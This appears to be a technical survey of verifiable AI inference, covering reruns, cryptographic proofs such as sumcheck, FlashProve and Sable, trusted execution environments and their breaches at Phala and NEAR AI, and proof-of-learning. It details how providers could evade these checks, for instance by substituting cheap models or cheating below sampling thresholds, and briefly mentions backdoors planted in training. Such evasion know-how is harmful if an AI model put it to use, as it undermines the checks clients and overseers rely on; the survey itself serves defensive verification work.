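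Gensyn's November 2026 documentation describes REE, a tool for running models of up to 72 billion weights with reproducible results. Each run produces a receipt that links the model, the prompt and the settings to the output. *Introducing REE*, by Ortega, Decker and Boneville, explains that validating a receipt only checks that it is consistent and unaltered, while verifying it means running the whole job again. A provider could presumably write a consistent receipt for an invented answer, so only the rerun tests whether the model produced the output. Some older receipts no longer reproduce in the current version of REE, so a checker may need the version that produced them.

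dcolley (2026), in *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey, describes Verde as the foundation of Gensyn's main network, which launched in April. REE's documented verification command, however, reruns the complete inference instead of searching for a disputed operation.

*Fortytwo* (2025), which describes a rival system, reports that ORA, the company behind opML, has processed millions of inferences without a successful attack. This is weak evidence that the incentives work, because an attack would go unnoticed if nobody checked the wrong answer.

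Hybrid designs use other evidence to shorten the wait. In *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (2025), a chip signs an attestation, a statement about the code it is running, and the network provisionally accepts the answer in less than a second. Challengers can still dispute the answer, first by layer and then by matrix multiplication. The provider must also supply a cryptographic proof for fewer than 1% of answers, chosen at random. dcolley reports that the system reached about 99% of a centralised service's throughput, but only in simulations.

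Base's *Proof Contracts* specifies a system for blockchain transactions that combines attestations with zero-knowledge proofs. An operator posts each result with one or the other. The result becomes final after seven days, or after one day if the operator supplies both. If the result has only an attestation, a challenger can defeat it with a single zero-knowledge proof of the part that went wrong, so the two sides don't need to bisect the computation. The same shortcut could work for a language model if someone could prove a piece of its computation quickly enough.

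## Cryptographic proofs that a model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference is a file that the provider sends with an answer, or later on request. The verifier can check it to confirm that a committed set of weights produced the output, without rerunning the model, waiting for a challenger or seeing the weights. The best-known kind is the zkSNARK, a short proof that reveals nothing about the provider's secret inputs. Generating a proof still takes far more computation than generating the answer. The mathematics builds on an old method for checking multiplication.

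### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a product without repeating the multiplication. Suppose a provider multiplies the matrices W and X and claims that the result is Y:

```
W = | 1  2 |     X = | 5  6 |     Y = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  51 |
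```

The bottom right number should be 50. The verifier picks a random vector r, here (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

```
X × r        =  (5 + 12,  7 + 16)    =  (17, 23)
W × (X × r)  =  (17 + 46, 51 + 92)   =  (63, 143)
Y × r        =  (19 + 44, 43 + 102)  =  (63, 145)
```

The second numbers differ, so Y is wrong. The verifier only multiplies matrices by vectors. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

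The check can miss an error for some choices of r. With r = (1, 0), the second column of Y is multiplied by zero, so the wrong number in that column has no effect on the result. If the verifier draws each number in r from p possible values, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/p, so p should be large. The provider also has to commit to Y before it learns r. If it knew that r would be (1, 2), it could write 45 and 49 in the bottom row, which gives 45 + 98 = 143 and passes.

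The verifier needs W for this check. Lim and Yong point out that if the weights are secret, a commitment to them doesn't let an auditor do the multiplication, so the provider must supply further proof. Even with public weights, the verifier needs a machine that can read all of them.

### The sumcheck protocol

Sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum with a huge number of terms by evaluating one formula at one point. Take the formula g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy. The provider claims that its values for all four combinations of x and y from 0 and 1 add up to 9. The check works like this:

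1. The provider adds up the two cases for y and sends what remains, which is 7x + 1. The verifier puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 5. The provider's formula gives 36, so the claim is now that g(5, 0) and g(5, 1) add up to 36.
3. The provider sends g(5, y) = 10 + 16y. The verifier gets 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 4. The provider's formula gives 74. The verifier computes g(5, 4) itself and also gets 74.

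Suppose the provider claims that the sum is 10. It has to send a false formula in step 1, perhaps 8x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 9 at x = 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value at a randomly chosen x. At x = 5 it gives 41 instead of 36, and the provider has to defend 41 in the next round with another false formula. This continues until the last step, where the verifier's own calculation shows that the claim is false. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds.

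Sumcheck suits neural networks because they rely heavily on matrix products, and every number in a matrix product is a sum of products. The provider works backwards from the answer, using sumcheck to turn a claim about each layer's output into claims about its input and its weights. The verifier is left with one claim about the request, which it can check, and others about the weights, which it can check directly only if it has them.

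### Committing to the weights

Sumcheck requires the provider to reveal a value that combines all the original data, but a Merkle tree only lets it reveal individual pieces. For example, two weights, 3 and 8, can be encoded as the formula f(x) = 3 + 5x, which gives 3 at x = 0 and 8 at x = 1. If the verifier's random number is 5, the provider must reveal f(5) = 28, which depends on both weights. For 400 billion weights, the formula has 39 variables instead of one. A polynomial commitment fixes the whole formula in advance and lets the provider reveal its value at any point, with a proof that the value is correct.

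The verifier doesn't have to be online to pick the random numbers. With the Fiat–Shamir method, the provider gets each one by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can write the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. This allows the provider to retry until it gets favourable numbers, the attack that Lim and Yong used against random draws of a few chunks. Retrying doesn't help when each attempt has a small enough chance of success. Solberg (2026) puts this chance at 2^−103 for the interactive form of *Sable*, a proof system for open-weight models. At that rate, 2^64 attempts would have about one chance in 500 billion of succeeding.

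A proof system is sound if a provider has only a negligible probability of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge is a separate property that protects the provider, because the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. A system can be sound without it. Anyone who sees that f(5) = 28 and f(2) = 13 can draw the line through both points and read off the weights, f(0) = 3 and f(1) = 8. Solberg's system lacks zero knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak closed weights. Zero-knowledge systems mix in random numbers to prevent this.

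### Why most proofs are about an integer model

These protocols use whole numbers modulo a prime p, so only the remainder after division by p counts. An equation that is false in ordinary arithmetic can therefore hold, such as 60 + 50 = 9 modulo 101. A provider could use this wraparound to change the computation and still pass, so the system must also prove that no number gets large enough to wrap around. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can already reach about half a billion.

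Softmax turns attention scores into positive shares that add up to 1. It is awkward to prove because it uses exponentials and a division, not just additions and multiplications. Proof systems usually replace these operations with a table of precomputed values, and the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in the table. For one sequence of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights, Solberg counts about 700 billion lookups.

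Floating-point arithmetic is harder to prove, because the result depends on the order of operations. Most systems therefore convert the model to integers, fix every rounding rule, and prove that the integer model produced the output. The proof does not cover the original floating-point model.

The two models often choose different words. Solberg reports that his integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit model have the same most probable token at 86.3% of positions in a standard text collection. Lim and Yong measured 84.8% to 84.9% for their own system. For FlashProve, Anthropic's proof system, Solberg cites mismatches at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Some of that difference probably comes from the 4-bit weights that FlashProve starts from. If mismatches are independent, a 6.8% mismatch rate leaves only about a 3% chance that 50 tokens in a row all match.

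The integer model can be nearly as accurate as the original. Solberg's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 points of the 16-bit models on MMLU and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But conversion can fail badly if it keeps too few bits. Lim and Yong's first attempt with TinyLlama, a small language model, kept only 12 bits for the numbers that pass between layers, and the model wrote nonsense. Keeping about 24 bits fixed the problem.

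A provider who wants to prove its answers therefore has to serve the integer model to its customers. If it serves the ordinary model, its proofs will fail wherever the two models disagree. Song adds that such failures leak information, because whether an answer can be proved depends on hidden activations. Someone who sends enough requests could learn about those activations from the pattern of missing proofs.

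### FlashProve

Proofs have become much faster in two years. zkLLM, published in 2024, could prove an inference by a model of up to 13 billion weights in under fifteen minutes, according to Solberg. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still proposed an alternative to zero-knowledge proofs for clients who already use a protocol that keeps their requests private. One of its methods was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge proof of a single pass through Llama 2 7B, but it offers different guarantees.

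In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers at EPFL, MIT and the proof company StarkWare released FlashProve, a proof system that takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on one H100 chip. The only earlier proof for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion weights, took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says FlashProve is meant to solve the problems of model substitution and tampering.

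Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the main measurements. The process looks like this:

1. The provider commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and has to be done once. Each client downloads 6.5 MB.
2. The provider answers requests and stores the text.
3. The provider proves the stored requests in batches. A batch of 24 takes about 221 to 226 seconds, or 111 tokens per second.
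4. The client downloads a proof of 18.78 MB and checks it on an ordinary processor, in 17 seconds with 24 threads or 21 seconds with one.

Proving one request alone runs at only 17 tokens per second, so the provider has a good reason to wait for a full batch. With a full batch, the client gets the proof nearly four minutes after proving begins.

Three design choices explain most of the speed. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token, and the proving work depends only on the weights used. The system proves finished text, so it can process all the tokens in parallel, as in prefill. It also keeps the weights in the server's main memory and moves them to the chip a few layers at a time, so one 80-gigabyte chip is enough, though the server needs about 290 gigabytes of main memory. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*, reports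 about 2,000 sumchecks per request.

One commitment covers about 16 million requests. The limit probably exists because each proof uses up some of the randomness that hides the weights. A single H100 would take almost five years to reach it, but a thousand would take less than two days. A large service would have to keep publishing new commitments, and clients would need a way to verify that each one was still for the same model.

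### What the formal verification covers

A mistake in a proof system can be disastrous, because a provider who finds it could prove anything. Claude, Anthropic's model, helped build FlashProve, and Constantin reports that the team used machine-checked proofs because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. The team wrote the protocol in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and used it to prove soundness, zero knowledge, and completeness (the verifier accepts honest proofs).

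*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes two programs for checking a FlashProve proof. The slow one is written in Lean, which guarantees that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. The fast one is written in C++ for daily use. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence but doesn't rule out a false proof that only the C++ program would accept. A client with a lot at stake could run both.

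Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean theorem statements and decide whether they express the right claim. According to 杨, the published repository contains nearly 400 megabytes of Lean code, about 95% of the total. A reader can skip the proofs, but understanding the theorem statements still takes specialist knowledge.

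The program that makes the proofs has not been formally verified, which is a risk mainly for the provider. If the program chose its random numbers badly, for instance, its proofs could leak information about the weights without anyone noticing. The lack of verification doesn't threaten clients, because a faulty proof should fail the check whatever produced it.

### What a FlashProve proof leaves out

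FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. That is enough for a short question and answer, but a coding agent often works with many times as much text.

The proof also covers less of the answer than the news reports suggest. Constantin describes a proof that the committed weights produced the reply, but Solberg writes that by default a proof checks only one token, the one the model considers most probable after the text in the window. A provider could then let a cheap model write the rest of the answer, and the proof would still be valid. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard that doesn't require each token to be the most probable choice.

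Most of the 111 tokens per second are therefore tokens that the system reads. With the default setting, one H100 checks about one output token every nine seconds.

FlashProve doesn't check random sampling either. Its default check assumes greedy decoding (temperature zero), but most chat services use some randomness. A provider could also cut a reply short, and the truncated reply would pass as complete.

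Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress". Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it.

### The overhead depends on the baseline

Pogorelec puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, rising to about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baseline was vLLM running the same model in 8-bit precision on eight H100s. Constantin also describes the baseline as running the model normally. Song gives a similar range, 71 to 93 times, but describes the baseline as prefill alone.

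The difference matters because prefill takes much less time per token than generating text. FlashProve's speed supports Song's reading. If one chip proves 111 tokens per second and ordinary inference is 72 times faster, each chip in the vLLM server must process about 8,000 tokens per second. That rate is plausible for prefill, which processes tokens in parallel, but looks very high for generating text. If prefill is three to five times as fast as generating text, the overhead compared with generation would be roughly 14 to 31 times.

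Both figures are correct, but a provider needs to know how its traffic divides between prompts and answers to estimate how much proofs would add to its bill. It would also have to include the cost of serving an integer model, which neither ratio covers.

Few services could afford to prove every answer, even at 14 times the cost of producing it. But the provider can make a proof after the verifier has picked an answer, so the verifier can ask for proofs of only a random sample. At an overhead of 72 to 94 times, proving one request in a thousand adds 7% to 9% to the computing bill. The earlier example of a provider that cheats on 5% of its tasks required 60 perfect checks, and FlashProve could prove 60 full windows in under ten minutes on one H100. However, the default setting covers only one token, so it is far from a perfect check.

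### Sable and what its verifier must afford

Solberg's Sable, from November 2026, covers much more of the answer and requires more from the verifier. Its proof includes every generated token, the stopping rule, and the random sampling. The sampling seed depends on a random number from the client, so the provider can't freely choose the seed.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, 32 billion weights |
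| Chip | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Maximum text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving time | About 222 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5 |
| Proof size | 18.78 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 to 56 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Output tokens covered by default | One | All |

Checking a Sable proof needs only one processor core and no copy of the weights, so the main burden is the proof's size. A proof is about 135 MiB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, so a client who sends a thousand such requests a day would have to download more than 130 gigabytes of proofs daily. Solberg recommends the current version for auditors, who would check a sample.

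The proof costs the provider 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens. Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times, measured against his own engine for the integer model. An optimised commercial engine would probably be faster, so the figure doesn't show that Sable is more efficient than FlashProve.

Because Sable's proofs gradually reveal the weights, only providers of open-weight models can use it safely. The weights leak after 20,000 proofs, which one chip would produce in about three weeks if it proved a 4,096-token request every 92.5 seconds. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, convert them and recompute the commitment, so the client knows exactly which model the provider has committed to. A client can't learn this from FlashProve's hidden commitment.

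Solberg wants to shrink the proof with recursion, which means making a second, shorter proof that the first one passes its check. The second proof could also hide the weights. So far he has cut the work it would have to cover by about three quarters and built one of its components.

### Proving a random part of the computation

A provider can also reduce the computation needed by proving only randomly drawn chunks of each answer, as in Lim and Yong's Sampled Layerwise Proofs. On TinyLlama, proving seven of 47 chunks took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them. With Llama 2 70B, on a machine with two terabytes of memory and no GPU, proving five of 163 chunks took about 21 minutes, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds.

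If only one of the 161 chunks is bad, each audit of three random chunks has a 3 in 161 chance of checking it, so 95% detection takes about 160 audits. This is the worst case for the verifier. A provider who cheats to save money would rarely skip just one chunk, because that saves less than 1% of the work. If half the chunks were bad, a single audit would check at least one of them about 87% of the time.

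Someone who wants to change one answer has a much better chance of avoiding detection. They could replace the activations at one point in the middle of the model and run the remaining layers correctly. Under Lim and Yong's accounting, only one chunk would then fail its check.

The prototype isn't ready for real disputes. It doesn't hide the weights, and its commitments depend on secret parameters that the test software generated on the same machine. Anyone who knows those parameters may be able to forge proofs. A real service would need parameters from a ceremony with many participants. FlashProve and Sable avoid the need for secret parameters by relying on hash functions.

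### Proving what the ordinary engine did

FlashProve-Next, by the independent researcher Song, tries to do without the integer model. The provider's engine runs in its usual floating-point format and records the numbers that pass between operations. Afterwards, a background program commits to this record and proves a random sample of the operations. Each check starts from the recorded inputs of that one operation, so rounding errors can't build up from layer to layer. The proof only has to show that the recorded output is within rounding distance of the right one. In Song's measurements on five models, none of about 3.8 million honest results fell outside the limits.

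The default guarantee is weak. It applies only when at least half of the computation, weighted by cost, is bad or at least half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. Song warns that a provider could skip just under half of the work on every response and still be accepted. A client can demand a stricter threshold, but the number of samples grows quickly:

| Share of bad work that the guarantee covers | Samples | Proving cost relative to the default |
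|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1× |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95× |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1× |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6× |

The default 315 samples consist of three groups of 105. If half the work in a group is bad, each sample has a one-half chance of missing it, so all 105 miss it with probability 2^−105. Song assumes that the provider can retry up to 2^64 times because it gets its random numbers from hashes, and wants the total chance of bad work passing to stay below 2^−40. If only a tenth of the work is bad, each sample misses it 90% of the time, and each group needs 691 samples to bring the chance that all of them miss it down to about 2^−105.

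Song's warning may be too pessimistic. If every sampled operation has to pass, 105 samples would also almost certainly expose a provider whose work was 49% bad. The stated guarantee doesn't cover this case, though, so a client can't rely on it. Song argues that the common ways to cheat make the share of bad work well above the threshold anyway. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the computation bad, and quantizing every matrix made 68% of it bad when he measured each multiplication separately. Replacing 49% of the tokens would save less than half the cost and require both models in memory, but for a large service, saving even a third would pay for a lot of memory.

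By design, the guarantee does not cover some larger savings in computation. A provider could erase the data for the earlier part of a conversation partway through the model, so the later layers have nothing to compute for it. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading and storing the prompt, while only around 4% of the computation would count as bad. He considers the trick too exotic to defend against fully. Dropping the least important links in the attention mechanism is harder to dismiss. In an idealised test on a small Qwen model with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens of context, this avoided 34% to 55% of the computation while staying within normal rounding differences. Recording one more number per step reduced the savings to 19% to 37%.

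FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model more than 600 times smaller than Maverick, took 450 seconds of GPU time. The mathematical argument that the newest version hides the weights is incomplete.

### Sampling the record without a full proof

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a method that is faster but provides even less certainty. The provider reveals only a few of the activations it committed to, along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for full proofs, but requires sending somewhat more data.

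The security of this method depends on the fact that models that do different things tend to have clearly different activations. A provider running a substitute model would therefore have trouble producing a record that looked right along a random path. Experiments with Llama 2 7B and an image classifier supported this. Three kinds of attack failed, including one that used gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, to reconstruct a convincing record.

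A sumcheck proof is secure even against unknown attacks, as long as its cryptographic assumptions hold. The evidence for this method is that particular attacks failed on particular models. The argument also concerns models that behave differently from the right one, so it may not apply to a lightly quantized copy. The method makes most sense for a provider who handles many requests and would lose a stake if one check failed.

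### What a valid proof leaves open

A different machine can generate FlashProve's proofs hours after the original answer, so an inspector who wants to know which chips ran the model needs evidence about the hardware.

The commitment also identifies a particular set of weights, "not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it. A provider could have one model tested for safety, commit to another and prove every answer correctly. An evaluator can prevent this by asking for proofs during the safety tests and publishing the commitment with the results, so that clients can compare it with the one behind their own answers. The tests would then have to use the integer model, because results from the ordinary model might not apply to it. The two may choose different tokens at 7% to 15% of positions, and nobody has tested whether they refuse the same harmful requests.

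An answer with a valid proof can also be wrong. Сизов mentions that a developer could prove that an advanced security model has checked a software library for vulnerabilities. The proof would show that the model wrote the report, but the model may have missed a vulnerability. The developer could also have run the check fifty times with slightly different prompts, obtained a valid proof for each report, and published only the one that found no problems.

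## Hardware that vouches for the code it runs

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, lets the client check the software that does the work, whereas proofs and reruns test the work itself. A TEE is a part of the machine that the chip isolates from the rest, including the operating system, and from the provider's administrators. The chip encrypts the TEE's memory and can sign an attestation of the code running inside. If that code loads the right weights and samples from them correctly, every answer should be what the client asked for.

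Intel and AMD build trusted execution environments (TEEs) into their server processors, and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have had a similar mode since the H100, so large language models can run inside a TEE. Companies usually sell this as private or confidential inference, because the isolation also hides the client's prompts from the provider.

### From a key in the chip to an encrypted prompt

The client's trust in the answer depends on a chain of steps:

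1. The chip maker gives each chip a secret key and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the TEE starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads. The result is called a measurement.
3. The client sends a random number. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and a new public key that the software inside has just generated.
4. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, and compares the measurement with one computed from the published source code.
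5. If they match, the client encrypts its prompt with the new public key, so that only the measured software can read it.

The random number stops the provider from reusing an old attestation after changing the software.

A measurement can cover many pieces of software, because the chip combines each new hash with the previous result. With H for the hash function, the sequence might be:

```
m1 = H(0,  H(firmware))
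m2 = H(m1, H(operating system))
m3 = H(m2, H(inference engine))
m4 = H(m3, H(weights))
```

Software can add to this record but can't erase anything from it, so a modified inference engine changes m3 and everything after it.

Some systems might stop at m3, since the weights are data and not code. Such a system would not have detected the weight swap at Prime Intellect. The intruder replaced the weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but, according to Prime Intellect, left the chat template, tokenizer and serving configuration alone, so only m4 would have changed.

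The GPU has its own key and attestation, and the client needs to know that the GPU is working with the attested processor. Otherwise a provider could show a genuine attestation from one GPU and run the model on another. Phala, a company that sells inference in TEEs, found two such gaps in its own system. According to its *dstack security update attestation pipeline hardening*, its public verification page had displayed GPU attestations without checking Nvidia's certificates, and its platform did not enforce the link between processor and GPU. Phala added the missing checks to the page and planned another that would run when the machine starts.

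### What it costs

The overhead is small because the chip still does arithmetic at its normal speed. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data moving between the processor and the GPU. Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues, some of them from Phala, benchmarked Nvidia's H100 in 2024 and measured an overhead below 7% for most language-model requests and close to zero for large models and long texts. For its newer Blackwell chips, Nvidia advertises nearly the same speed with or without the protection.

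With 7% overhead, a service that needs 100 chips would need 107. FlashProve's proofs add far more overhead. Rerunning a random 1% of answers adds less, but leaves the other 99% unchecked.

### What the client trusts instead of the provider

The client has to trust the chip maker first. The maker could sign a certificate for a key that isn't in any chip, and so could a thief who stole the maker's signing key. Attestations signed with such a key would look genuine. This is one reason rival states would be reluctant to rely on each other's chips.

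Firmware, the software built into the chip, can also have security flaws. The chip maker fixes them with updates, and an attestation includes the firmware version, but this protects a client only if it rejects old versions. Phala's verifier now enforces this check by default. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, a 2025 review of the software underneath Phala's service, also found that the library for verifying attestations did not check for revoked certificates. A client using it could have accepted a key that the chip maker had already withdrawn.

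The next assumption is that nobody has tampered with the machine. Researchers with physical access broke the protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia in 2025, and *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports another such attack. Chip makers often exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent, but Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that TEEs are supposed to protect against exactly this threat. A provider suspected of cheating owns the machine and can open it in private, with as much time as it needs.

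TEEs are more convincing when the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company, because then the provider can't open them. But the client still needs evidence of where the machine is, and after one of the 2025 attacks, Phala (2025) acknowledged that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes attempts to provide this evidence, including Proof of Cloud, which relies on witnesses to link a TEE to a known cloud operator. For Intel's and AMD's current TEEs, Google Cloud's attestations contained no real endorsement from Google as operator. Even with such an endorsement, the client would have to trust the cloud company and its guards, so this approach doesn't help a client who suspects the data centre's owner.

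### Every program inside has to be right

The client also trusts all the software inside the TEE, and everything that can influence it. WhatsApp uses TEEs to run AI on messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a flaw in this system, which loaded some configuration files after the chip had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used one of these files to make the system load extra code that copied every message, and the attestation would still have been valid. Meta has since restricted what the files can contain.

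In June 2026 an attacker got into some Phala customers' TEEs through the service's management interface. According to Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026), the attacker added a script that ran before the customer's own software and may have read decrypted secrets. zkSecurity had found the year before that code running at this stage could leak secrets, although the two flaws may not be the same.

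The encryption can fail even if the software works as intended. Venice, a reseller of private inference, passes encrypted prompts to TEEs run by other companies. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, explains that the key for encrypting the answer travels in the unencrypted part of the request, which Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider at Venice could therefore insert another key and read the answers. The security researcher KTibow reported the problem in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews since March had missed it, including Miller's.

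Open source code makes such reviews possible, but few people are paid to do them. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software shared by Phala and its competitor NEAR AI. zkSecurity did that audit and left related components unreviewed. He knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for finding bugs in this software.

### How OpenRouter came to remove three providers

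Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services. Each contained a web link and fake login credentials that appeared nowhere else, so if anyone used them, the researchers knew which prompt that person had read. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" flag, which is supposed to mean the provider doesn't store them.

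This is a spot-check for privacy that works like the planted tasks described earlier. Its detection rate is hard to estimate because a thief who reads a prompt but never tries the credentials goes unnoticed.

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller writes that they were apparently AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala received 40 to 75 billion tokens a day from OpenRouter until 11 November, when the traffic stopped.

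One of the three providers runs only TEE-based inference, although TEE providers carry 0.5% or less of OpenRouter's tokens. This is weak evidence against TEE providers because the sample is very small, and the details of what went wrong at Phala matter more.

### Phala: a server in development mode

The breached server at Phala was running in a development mode that bypassed the TEE's protection, according to Miller, citing Phala's incident report. The attacker also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the theft. Steve Phillips, an open source developer, had already reported that Phala's production traffic was passing through software left in development mode.

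The incident shows that a provider can advertise TEEs and still handle requests without their protection, but it is little evidence of how strong the hardware is. A client who demanded an attestation of the production software before sending each prompt would normally have refused to use this server, because development software has a different measurement. This safeguard still depends on a careful verifier, since zkSecurity had found the checks for debug mode incomplete.

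Most of Phala's traffic came through OpenRouter, and customers who use a router rarely check the final server themselves. Dragos notes that every company along the route can normally read the whole prompt and response. Attestation protects these customers only if the router checks it for them, which requires trusting the router, or if they encrypt their prompts so that only the TEE can decrypt them.

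Sometimes a service provides no attestation to check. When amiller, who wrote the public tracker *Is private inference real yet?*, requested one for a Venice model with "e2ee" (end-to-end encryption) in its name, the server replied that none was available.

### NEAR AI: a flaw in the attested software

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder used a flaw in the serving engine SGLang to run code on one inference server, even though the TEE was running. On 8 November, the intruder could have watched the requests on that server, including confidential ones. From there, the intruder reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents, which were running outside the TEE.

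According to Miller, the attack used an SGLang control function that updates the weights and can turn incoming data into running code. The function is meant to require a password, but NEAR AI had never set one. NEAR AI's proxy, the program that receives outside requests, was supposed to block access to the function, but a second bug let the attacker's request through.

A client who checked the attestation correctly would have confirmed that the server had loaded the published version of SGLang with the published settings, but the intruder could still read the prompts. The measurement records what the machine loads, so it doesn't normally change when an attacker later tricks that software into running something else. NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but not from a vulnerability in the software running inside.

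The published settings did give outsiders a chance to find the problem. teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images. In August it noted the missing password, and in September that only the proxy stood between the control functions and outside requests. It didn't notice that one of those functions could run code or that the proxy had a hole. Later it wrote that its audits had "recorded the open door" but missed both steps of the attack.

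NEAR AI fixed the flaw on all its servers and reported it to SGLang's developers. A fix changes the software's measurement, so clients have to accept the new value and reject the old one. Otherwise, a provider could go back to the vulnerable version and still pass the check.

### Attestation compared with the other checks

A working TEE protects every answer before the client acts on it, whereas spot-checks will probably miss a single malicious command. A TEE also doesn't need identical arithmetic on different chips, a shared seed, or public weights. The developer of a closed model can have the weights measured without revealing them, though someone the client trusts still has to read the code and confirm that the measured weights are the right ones.

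TEEs are also better than checks on answers at addressing the fourth claim from the beginning, that the machine did nothing else. None of those checks could have exposed the thefts that Dragos found. But an attestation covers only the protected environment, so the provider can still use other chips in the same building however it likes.

The main disadvantage of TEEs is that a broken one can fail completely without anyone noticing. A provider who extracts a chip's signing key could serve a cheap model for every request and attach a valid attestation to each answer. Spot-checks are much better at catching this, because a few reruns would expose the cheap model even though the attestations are valid. Some systems already combine attestations with challenges for this reason. A client who uses a TEE for privacy should probably do the same on a small scale, by rerunning a few answers and planting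 a few fake credentials of its own. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continuously.

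## Proof-of-learning and the checking of training runs

The checks described so far can show that a certain set of weights answered a query, but not how the trainer made those weights. The trainer might have used data it had promised to leave out, or skipped part of the training that a customer paid for. It might also have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. Benchmarks can easily miss backdoors, as Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *OVIG*, a scheme for checking outsourced training.

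A hash of the weights can link a check of training to a check of inference. If a verified training record ends with weights that have a certain hash, and a provider proves that weights with the same hash produced an answer, the client can trace the answer back to the training data. But the hashes match only if the provider serves exactly the weights that came out of training. Providers often quantize the weights first, and FlashProve and Sable need integer versions. In those cases, someone with access to the original weights also has to repeat the conversion and check that the result matches.

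### What the trainer records

Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. At each step the model processes a batch of data, and the computer calculates a gradient for every weight, which is how fast the model's error would change if that weight changed. It then updates the weight:

```
new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient
```

With a weight of 0.80, a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 0.75. An epoch is one pass through all the data.

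Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer keep a record of this process. They wanted to settle disputes about who owns a stolen model, and to check work done by untrusted machines. The record contains a checkpoint of the weights every k steps, the data used in each batch, hashes of that data, and settings such as the learning rate. The trainer encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and publishes it. The verifier does the following:

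1. It checks the starting weights. If the trainer says they were random, a statistical test compares them with the claimed distribution. If training started from an existing model, that model needs a record of its own.
2. For each epoch, it measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the Q largest moves.
3. It loads the checkpoint before each of these moves, checks the data against the hashes, and repeats the k training steps.
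4. It compares its own weights with the trainer's next checkpoint, and accepts the segment if the distance between them is at most a threshold, δ.

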